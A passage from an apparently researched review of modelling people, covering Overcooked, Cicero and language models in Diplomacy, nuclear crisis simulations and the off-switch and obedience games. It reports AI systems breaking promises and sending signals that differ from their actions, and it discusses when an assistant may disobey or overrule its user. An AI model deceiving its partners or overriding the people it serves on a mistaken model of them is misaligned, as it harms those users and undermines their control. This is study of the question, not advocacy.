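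They then tested real cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The cooks need to divide up the work and stay out of each other's way, but they can't send each other messages in the game.

The researchers trained one agent by self-play, another in a small population of agents that learned together, and a third with an imitation of human play as its partner. To make the imitation, they recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half of the recordings to predict a player's next action. They trained a second imitation on the other half and used it as a simulated person in the tests.

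The first two agents did very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with human imitation did much better with the simulated person, but not as well as an agent that had trained with that exact partner.

In the test with real people, 60 participants each played with one of the three agents in all five kitchens, for 400 time steps per kitchen. The agent trained with human imitation scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than with each other.

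The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Of about 300 games, the researchers removed 41 in which people did nothing, stopped early or seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agent's mistakes suggest that its strategy assumed a partner like itself. In one kitchen, it used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it played as if its partner would go round in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. In effect, it had a misspecified human model, a model of a person based on a wrong assumption. Carroll and colleagues suspect the gap was smaller with real people because they learned to work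 around such habits, which the simulated person could not do.

An equilibrium strategy would not have solved this problem. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria, and choosing between them at random works half the time whatever the other cook does. But a cook who knows that 90% of people keep right can pass 90% of the time by keeping right too.

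An AI can also fail by relying too heavily on its model of a partner. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that calculated a nearly perfect response to a given partner model. In simulation, it did well when that model was exact. When it planned with the first human imitation but played with the second, the pair often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. These loops were more likely because neither the planner nor its partner ever varied its choices at random.

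### Practising with many partners

Carroll and colleagues recognised that their agent might have benefited more from its partner's varied behaviour than from the partner's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many different kitchens. Later researchers have had considerable success using varied training without human data.

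One such method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents separately and keeps copies from early in their training, when they were still unskilled. A new agent then practises with both the trained agents and the early copies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent to deal with several conventions, such as different ways of moving round the kitchen. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

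In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. They trained a population of self-play agents in many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a final agent with this population, again in many kitchens. The final agent played with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher on average than five rival agents, although four of them had trained in those two kitchens. Participants also rated it as the most likely to adapt to them.

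This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with strangers without having learned from human games. However, none of the rivals in the human test had trained with a model of human play, so we can't tell from the study whether adding one would help further.

The agent learned to model its partners. Zhang and colleagues trained part of its network to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends on what the partner does. The agent estimated how skilled each partner was from that partner's behaviour, and it predicted the next movements of AI partners much better than chance. It did worse with unfamiliar AI agents when trained without the prediction task.

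*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that training with a variety of imperfect partners also helped agents cooperate with 40 human participants. But agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, which the paper attributes to participants' differing experience of the game.

An agent trained with varied partners may still fail with a person whose preferences none of them shared. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored what the person was doing and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill, but they had all learned to maximise the same score.

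The team's score also may not show how much the person is adapting. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs improved over repeated games of Overcooked, while the scores of people paired with an AI stayed level. Yet the people paired with the AI tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to their partner.

### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War and compete for cities and regions called supply centres. Whoever controls a majority of them wins. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all of them submit their orders simultaneously. One player's units can support another's, but promises are not binding.

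Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so the total to be won is fixed, as in poker. But with more than two players, a fixed total doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share. Suppose three people divide €3 by majority vote. Any two can take €1.50 each and leave the third with nothing, however the third votes. To get a share, a player needs others to want to deal with them.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of the team's earlier self-play programs was superhuman at two-player versions of the game. It did badly in games with several people, even when players could not send messages, because it did not play as potential human allies expected. More computing power would not necessarily help, since self-play can settle on a strategy that works perfectly between copies of the program but makes no sense to people. In other experiments,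 self-play agents that had to communicate developed a language that people couldn't understand. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play succeeded in six-player poker because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### Cicero's penalty for straying from human play

Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system developed at Meta, combines a language model for writing messages with a planner for choosing moves. Its developers obtained 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website, about 40,000 of them with messages, and trained a model to imitate the players. This model predicts what a person would do, given the position and the conversation so far. Imitation alone was unreliable, partly because a model trained this way can learn accidental links between players' messages and their moves.

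Cicero therefore assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do. It predicts that player *i* will try to maximise

U(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The terms have these meanings:

- πᵢ is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each set of orders the player could submit.
- π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players.
- u is the player's expected value, or how well the player can expect to do with these policies.
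- τᵢ is the anchor policy, the probabilities that the imitation model predicts for a person in this position.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy strays from the anchor. It is the average, under πᵢ, of log(πᵢ/τᵢ), so it is 0 if the two are identical and large if the policy favours orders that people rarely give.
- λ sets the size of the penalty for straying.

If the other players' policies are fixed, a player's best policy chooses each set of orders *a* with probability proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected value of those orders. Cicero repeats this calculation for the players, updating each policy in response to the others.

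For example, suppose France has promised not to attack England. The imitation model gives a 10% chance that a person in France's position would attack anyway. Attacking has an expected value of 0.30, and keeping the promise 0.20.

| λ | Predicted chance that France attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |

A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, while a small one amounts to assuming that France is almost perfectly rational. Language models made that mistake when they predicted people's choices between gambles.

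Cicero then chooses its own orders as a best response to these predictions, with a much weaker pull towards human play (λ = 0.003) than it assumes for other players. In France's place it would attack, since the penalty would reduce the value of attacking only from 0.30 to about 0.29. Cicero also used a penalty of this kind during self-play, when it learned the value of different positions.

The conversation changes the anchor policy and therefore the prediction. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed ending a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and moved its fleet away as promised. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and prepared to defend itself. To judge whether a player will keep a promise, Cicero relies on the imitation model and on whether the player would gain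 by breaking it, not on a separate lie detector.

### Forty games and a closer look

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Seven equally successful players would have scored about 14% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Negotiation lasted only five minutes per turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues think may have helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

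*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Cicero won through negotiation or through tactics. Two to four people played in each of 24 games, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if it were only as skilled as the people. Supply centre counts are better evidence of its skill. Cicero averaged more centres than people did with all seven powers, although the gap was very small as Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and largest as Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

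Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little, at least when it played against itself. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven copies could send messages. In some games, the researchers replaced those messages with random ones from old games. Compared with random messages, the most useful type of real message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Messages may matter more with people, who might not ally with a player who writes nonsense.

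In the games with people, the researchers also measured honesty and persuasion. Players marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. They also entered their planned orders before negotiating, so the researchers could see when someone changed a plan to follow a suggestion.

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a detected broken promise | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
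| Messages the sender marked as a lie | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the recipient suspected | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

(The second row divides the published number of lies by the number of messages sent to each type of player.)

Cicero appears to have broken its promises less often than people did, but the evidence is weak, because only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real. The result fits Cicero's design, since it bases each message on the orders it currently plans to give, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as largely honest. However, Cicero revises its plans after every message, so it can make a promise that matches its plan and break it a few minutes later. It also holds back messages that would hurt its own prospects, such as a warning of an attack.

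People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They were poor at detecting lies, catching only five of the 45 that other people told them. Unlike the players in 2022, they knew that some of their opponents were bots, and they became fairly good at recognising them by the end of a game. They also lied more to Cicero, which Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest may be because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge. A model trained on games between people may therefore overestimate how often people will keep their promises when they know they are dealing with an AI.

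### Language models in Diplomacy

More recent work uses general language models with no special training in Diplomacy. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many of these studies focus more on who wins than on how the models negotiate. The results suggest that a model that plans well does not necessarily deal well with others. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 ended up with far less territory with negotiation than without it, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline.

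*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2. Each played France in a series of games against six copies of a smaller model. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Both studies tested models against other models, and those models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest ones would negotiate with people.

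*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's predictions to look for deception. It compares what a player proposes with the orders Cicero predicts, and treats a mismatch as a possible warning sign. This could help someone decide whether to trust an offer, but an honest player with an unusual plan might also look suspicious.

### Typical players and particular people

The human models in Overcooked and Diplomacy mostly described typical players. Carroll and colleagues used one imitation model per kitchen to represent every player. Cicero responded to individual opponents' messages and moves during a game, but it couldn't see usernames and had no player-specific record of earlier games. The personal chess models, by contrast, often learned from thousands of games by one player.

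A model of typical play was enough to make Cicero a strong player and to make an Overcooked agent a better partner. Neither would have been able to use it to identify which Diplomacy players keep their promises or which Overcooked partners dislike handling onions. Carroll and colleagues suggest training several human models and choosing the one that best fits the current partner's behaviour, which would require only a few observations of each new person.

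The agent would still have to act while it made those observations. Against a single rival with fixed stakes, it can play an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a minimum average payoff while it learns. With a partner or a possible ally, even its first move relies on an assumption about the other person, and if that assumption is wrong, it may lose the person's help before it has learned anything.

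## Simulated heads of state and crisis games

Intelligence agencies tried to predict particular leaders long before they had language models. In 1978, US President Jimmy Carter spent 13 days at Camp David mediating between Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin. *Bringing the Leader Back In*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes him recalling "poring over psychological analyses" of two of the protagonists. The analyses came from a CIA unit founded by Jerrold Post, a pioneer of political psychology. The talks ended in an agreement, but that doesn't prove the profiles were right, since nobody knows how Carter would have done without them.

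The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a January 2025 New York Times article, describes a CIA tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The analysts already combined spies' reports with public information to profile leaders and predict their behaviour, and the chatbot is meant to help with this work. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as an example of software that the CIA had deployed quickly and cheaply. The article gives no figures for how accurately the chatbot predicts leaders' behaviour.

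An analyst could easily overestimate how well a virtual president predicts the real one's decisions. If it answers fluently, in the right tone and with the right grievances, it will sound convincing even when the real president would choose differently.

### Officials who vote

Predictions about judges, central bankers and legislators are easier to check because these officials repeatedly vote on a few options, and many of their votes are public. But high accuracy can be misleading here too, since simple baselines such as party or past voting may also do very well.

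Suppose a legislator votes with her party 95 times out of 100. Predicting that she will always follow the party line is 95% accurate and requires knowing only her party. A program that predicts four of her five rebellions, but also seven that never happen, is only 92% accurate, yet a party leader trying to win a close vote would learn more from it.

Past votes can be an equally strong baseline. If a central banker votes to hold interest rates at ten meetings in a row and to cut them at the next four, predicting that she will repeat her last vote is wrong only once. The mistake comes at the first cut, which is probably the vote investors most wanted to predict.

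### Why leaders are harder to predict

A head of state makes many decisions, but few resemble the ones a rival government most needs to predict. A president may face a naval blockade once in a career or never. By contrast, the personal chess models needed thousands of games before they clearly improved on a general model.

Most of what the public knows about a leader's views comes from speeches and interviews, which staff help to prepare and which are meant to influence voters, allies and enemies. A digital twin built from speeches may therefore imitate the leader's public positions very well and still be wrong about what he would accept in private.

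Leaders also decide with the help of advisers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisory committee held 43 hours of recorded meetings, which the public did not hear at the time. Even a model of Kennedy alone would have had to predict what his advisers would tell him and which of them would persuade him.

A leader often benefits from being hard to predict. Survey participants have little reason to mislead a researcher, but a government in a crisis may want to exaggerate its strength or hide its limits, which is how private information can lead to war. The government may also change its plans if it learns what the other side expects.

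### A simulated nuclear crisis

Since real crises are rare, some researchers simulate them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads but far more soldiers. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

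In every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next action, stating its confidence and reasons. Finally, it announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (its action). Both sides acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. For the analysis, Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000.

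The simulation also included accidents. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Separating signals from actions showed how often the models did what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions were within 50 points of its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was less reliable when the stakes were higher. It matched 84% of its signals when its actions were below 200 points, but between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

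Payne calls this cunning deception, but according to the description of the simulation, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the action it accompanied. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead an opponent about Claude's current move, though it could affect how much the opponent trusted Claude later.

### How well the models predicted each other

Payne compared each forecast with the opponent's actual move.

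| Model making the forecast | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Claude's forecasts were the most accurate and had almost no bias. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, while Gemini expected too much aggression. Payne suggests that Gemini's bias may explain why it responded so aggressively to perceived threats.

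GPT-5.2 also misread some of Claude's moves. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that the move might be deliberate. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 seemed to assume that its opponent valued consistency as much as it did. A negotiator who makes the same mistake may wait for a rival to correct what is really a deliberate strategy.

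The scale makes these scores hard to interpret. All the conventional actions lie between 3 and 100 points, so a model that predicted a small border raid (50) was still within 50 points if its opponent launched an all-out conventional war (100). The nuclear actions are further apart, so a model that predicted a nuclear strike on a military target (450) was off by 125 points if the strike hit a base in the model's own homeland (575).

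GPT-5.2's average may also make it look like a better forecaster than it is. In its 40-turn game against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). About 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts came from that game, and they were probably easier than forecasts about Claude or Gemini.

The scores would be more informative if compared with a baseline, the simplest being to predict that the opponent will repeat its last move. Suppose an opponent chooses a major conventional attack (80) on each of the first 18 turns and a series of nuclear strikes (725) on the 19th. This rule would have an average error of about 36 points, less than half of Claude's average, but would still miss the move that decided the game.

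### When the deadline approached

Something like this happened in several games. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its highest action in a game was typically 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one.

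In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory after ten turns. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude interpreted this as weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a show of force (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities (850), which under the game's rules gained it enough territory to win outright.

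Gemini made a similar mistake near the end of a 20-turn game. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose all-out conventional war (100), reasoning that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority". In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of the study, Payne (2026) singles out this passage as a disastrous misreading. GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes on military targets (725), and an accident turned them into a full nuclear attack (1,000). Even without the accident, Gemini's forecast was 625 points too low.

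In another game, Gemini raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a much more serious threat (950), and an accident again turned it into a full attack, so Gemini's forecast was less wrong than it looks from the outcome. Although Gemini could not have predicted the accident, it could have allowed for the risk of one.

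In all three games, the models relied too much on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint. GPT-5.2 had shown that restraint when it still had a chance to recover later, but close to the deadline, restraint meant certain defeat. Predicting an opponent requires considering what it would gain by changing its behaviour, as well as how it has behaved so far.

The formula that Cicero uses to predict Diplomacy players combines a player's past behaviour with what the player stands to gain, and λ sets the weight on past behaviour. Suppose GPT-5.2's record suggests a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on any turn. Early in the game, a strike would improve its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, and with λ = 0.1 the formula puts the chance of a strike at about 3%. On the last turn, restraint means certain defeat and a strike offers an even chance of winning, so the formula gives 75%. These inputs are invented,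 and nobody knows the right value of λ for a real leader, but the calculation shows how quickly a good record of past behaviour can become misleading.

Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, they read that losing would end their government and that "all options must be considered". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the mildest scenario with a deadline, a race to control mineral deposits, so threats to its survival can't explain the whole change.

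### How often the games escalated

At least one side took an action of 450 points or more in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached 850 or more. Payne describes the 95% as nuclear use, which may be slightly too high, because two actions above 450 are only threats, and on three occasions a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice through accidents and once because Gemini chose it.

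No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and strikes that were followed by another move, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. A side won by gaining enough territory. In most cases, the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that conceded while its opponent attacked lost territory. The rules counted a nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched in the same turn, which meant a model could win by destroying its opponent's cities.

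The game also left out the peaceful deal that, in Fearon's theory, both sides would prefer to war. Fighting wore down both armies, but any territorial gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. A model that never conceded may have responded sensibly to these rules, and might behave differently if peace were worth something to both sides.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions against applying Payne's results to the real world, because the scenarios were so extreme. It also notes that Payne did not use the companies' strongest models, which a defence ministry presumably would use.

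### A different game with different results

Another wargame supports the idea that the rules matter. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players control Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and could propose any move, instead of choosing from a list.

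In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

In an earlier article, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame AI players' escalation on the models' training data, which contain much more writing about deterrence and coercion than about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the game matter more than the models' own tendencies.

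They ran each of their three versions only a few times, and they say the results can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the players' goals and the freedom to propose any move, so they don't know which difference mattered. Both explanations could be partly right, since an explicit goal may lead a model to escalate because its training data contain so many examples of states pursuing such goals by force.

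This sensitivity is a serious problem for predicting leaders. The simulation's designer has to decide what the leader wants, and that decision may largely determine the result. If an analyst instructs a simulated president to win a border dispute and the simulation ends in war, the analyst has learned little about whether the real president wants to win it enough to go to war.

### Human experts and simulated players

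Payne argues that AI simulations can be a powerful tool for strategy if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. His own tournament had no human players, so it can't show how people would have acted under the same rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models played the same wargame, a fictional conflict between the United States and China with two rounds of decisions and 21 possible actions. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. According to Payne's summary of the study, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

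The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also changed when the researchers had them act out the team's discussion instead of asking only for its decisions. The players in these simulated discussions hardly engaged with each other, so simulating a leader with a realistic group of advisers doesn't guarantee a realistic discussion.

The simulations could not reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences, which is the study's most relevant finding for predicting individuals. Even where the models matched the experts, they matched them as a group. The study is from March 2024, and newer models may do better, although recent digital twins still made limited use of personal information.

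*Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame about NATO's defence of the Arctic in which an AI system made Russia's decisions. Its designers gave the system a simple weighted model of Russian priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the limits on escalation. The system put real pressure on the human players but tended to act like a highly rational state. Wolfe, who wrote the report, concludes that it did not capture the volatile, personality-driven decisions that characterise Russian behaviour in a crisis.

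Language models also assumed people were too rational when they predicted choices between gambles, but the error is harder to measure here. Nobody can calculate the expected value of a president's decision to mobilise troops, so the judgement that the simulated Russia was too rational has to rest on expert opinion.

### Seven real leaders in 160 runs

ARENA, a simulation platform from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), comes closer to simulating particular leaders. Each simulated leader is a language-model agent with a five-layer psychological profile based on ratings by political psychologists (HCSS, *ARENA*, 2026). HCSS used ARENA to study how a ceasefire in Ukraine might break down, with seven simulated leaders representing Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO.

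The researchers combined four possible causes of the breakdown with four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or a cyberattack on Europe's power grid. They ran each of the 16 combinations ten times, for 160 runs in total. According to *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (Willemsen, 2026), which announces the resulting report, the findings highlight the cohesion of the Western coalition and the behaviour of individual leaders. The report makes seven recommendations to NATO and European governments.

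HCSS says that ARENA is not a forecasting tool and presents its findings as hypotheses. HCSS is right to be cautious, because repeating a simulation shows how much its results vary but not how closely they match reality. If the simulated Putin backs down in nine of ten runs, the real Putin doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of backing down, because a mistake in his profile would affect all ten runs.

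Ten runs are also too few to rule out less likely outcomes. If a simulated scenario leads to nuclear use 20% of the time, there is an 11% chance that none of the ten runs will show it.

The simulations can be useful even when their predictions are inaccurate. They may reveal a combination of events that planners had not considered, such as a cyberattack during a dispute over who broke the ceasefire. A government can prepare for that combination without knowing how likely it is, as long as the preparation is cheap and does not depend on one leader reacting in a particular way.

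Researchers could test whether the profiles matter by giving the simulated French president the German chancellor's profile and running the same scenarios again. If the results stayed much the same, the simulation would be responding mainly to each country's situation and not to the leader's personality. If they changed, the profiles would have an effect, but it might not match the effect of the real leaders' personalities.

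To test accuracy, researchers need to compare predictions with real decisions. Past crises make a poor test because a language model may have read about them in training. It would be better to record predictions before the leaders decide, then check whether they are more accurate than two baselines, which are predicting that a leader will do what they did last time and predicting that they will do what most leaders would do in the same position.

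Such a test would need about 100 predictions to distinguish a predictor that is right 60% of the time from a 50% baseline. Leaders don't face 100 crises, but they make many smaller decisions, such as whether to attend a summit, veto a resolution or respond to new sanctions. A predictor that did well on these would deserve more trust than an untested one. But it might still fail in a crisis, just as GPT-5.2's restraint in the early turns was a poor guide to what it would do at the deadline.

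## Assistants that misjudge the person they work for

A negotiator only has to predict what a rival will decide, but an assistant must also choose whether to follow its user's decisions. If a user tells it to cancel a flight, it can obey, ask whether she is sure, or ignore the order because it predicts she will regret cancelling. The best choice depends on how well the assistant knows what she wants and on how often she makes mistakes, and it may misjudge both.

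### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this choice to a simple model. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose Maria's assistant receives an offer for her bicycle. It doesn't know how attached she is to the bicycle, so it estimates a 60% chance that selling is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Selling at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4), and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant shows Maria the offer and she always decides correctly, she sells only when selling is good for her, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

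Now suppose that Maria makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the sale is good or bad for her. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so up to that point the assistant should let her decide.

| Maria's true error rate | Value of deferring | Value of selling at once | Loss if the assistant assumes she errs half the time | Loss if the assistant assumes she never errs |
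|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that wrongly estimates *e* at 0.5 expects deferring to yield only 1, so it sells without asking. This leaves Maria 4 worse off if she is reliable, whereas trusting her when she decides no better than a coin toss leaves her only 1 worse off.

When a good and a bad outcome matter equally, as here, the assistant should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. The guess that Maria wants to sell is wrong 40% of the time, so the threshold is 0.4. An assistant that was 95% sure she wants to sell would overrule her if she erred more than 5% of the time. If the true chance was only 60% and she erred 10% of the time, overruling her would earn her 2 instead of 5. Overconfidence about what she wants can therefore hurt her as much as underestimating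 her judgement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad for her. They also modeled people who make mistakes, but make them less often when more is at stake. In this model, the chance that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, she makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% when only 1 is.

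If the assistant's uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, on average, and C is the chance that she overrules the assistant's best guess. Deferring is therefore most useful when the assistant is very uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to what is good for her. It is least useful in a case like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would press an off switch more or less at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the best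 choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making an assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would then have trouble choosing anything useful to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Excess uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

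### When disobedience helps

In the off-switch game, the person decides only once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from them what the person wants. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of them is correct, the best robot gets better results for them on average than one that always obeys. For example, if someone has ordered coffee without sugar 50 times and then presses the button for sugar, there is good reason to suspect a mistake.

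The robot can achieve this gain only by sometimes disobeying the person it works for. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are weaker evidence of it.

A misspecified model of the user can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose a travel assistant assumes that its user cares only about low prices and short flights. She orders a four-hour flight for €200 when a two-hour flight costs €100. The assistant's model can't explain this order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the cheaper flight. But she chose the longer route because it stops in the city where her sister lives.

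Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions that differed in ten features. A robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Giving the travel assistant too many possible reasons for an order is therefore safer than giving it too few.

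Misjudging how often the person errs did less harm. Milli and colleagues' robot chose the preferences that made her past orders most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the robot assumes that she is twice as error-prone as she is, its estimates of how much she cares about each feature all double. Their ratios stay the same, so it picks the same action. The mistake could change the action of a robot that also started with assumptions about what people usually want, because the error rate determines how far her orders should change those assumptions.

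They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one alone, whether some set of preferences in its model would have led it to the same choice. A model with the right features almost always contains such a set, so if the robot often fails to find one, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

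These results all assume that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer than minor ones. People also make the same mistake repeatedly, and a robot may then interpret it as a preference.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Suppose Ruth pays €40 a month for a gym she never visits. An assistant could predict perfectly that she will keep paying and not going, but what it should do depends on her reason. If she wants to get fit and keeps putting it off, it should remind her to go. If she has lost interest and forgotten the payments, it should cancel the membership. If she likes knowing that she could go, it should leave the membership alone.

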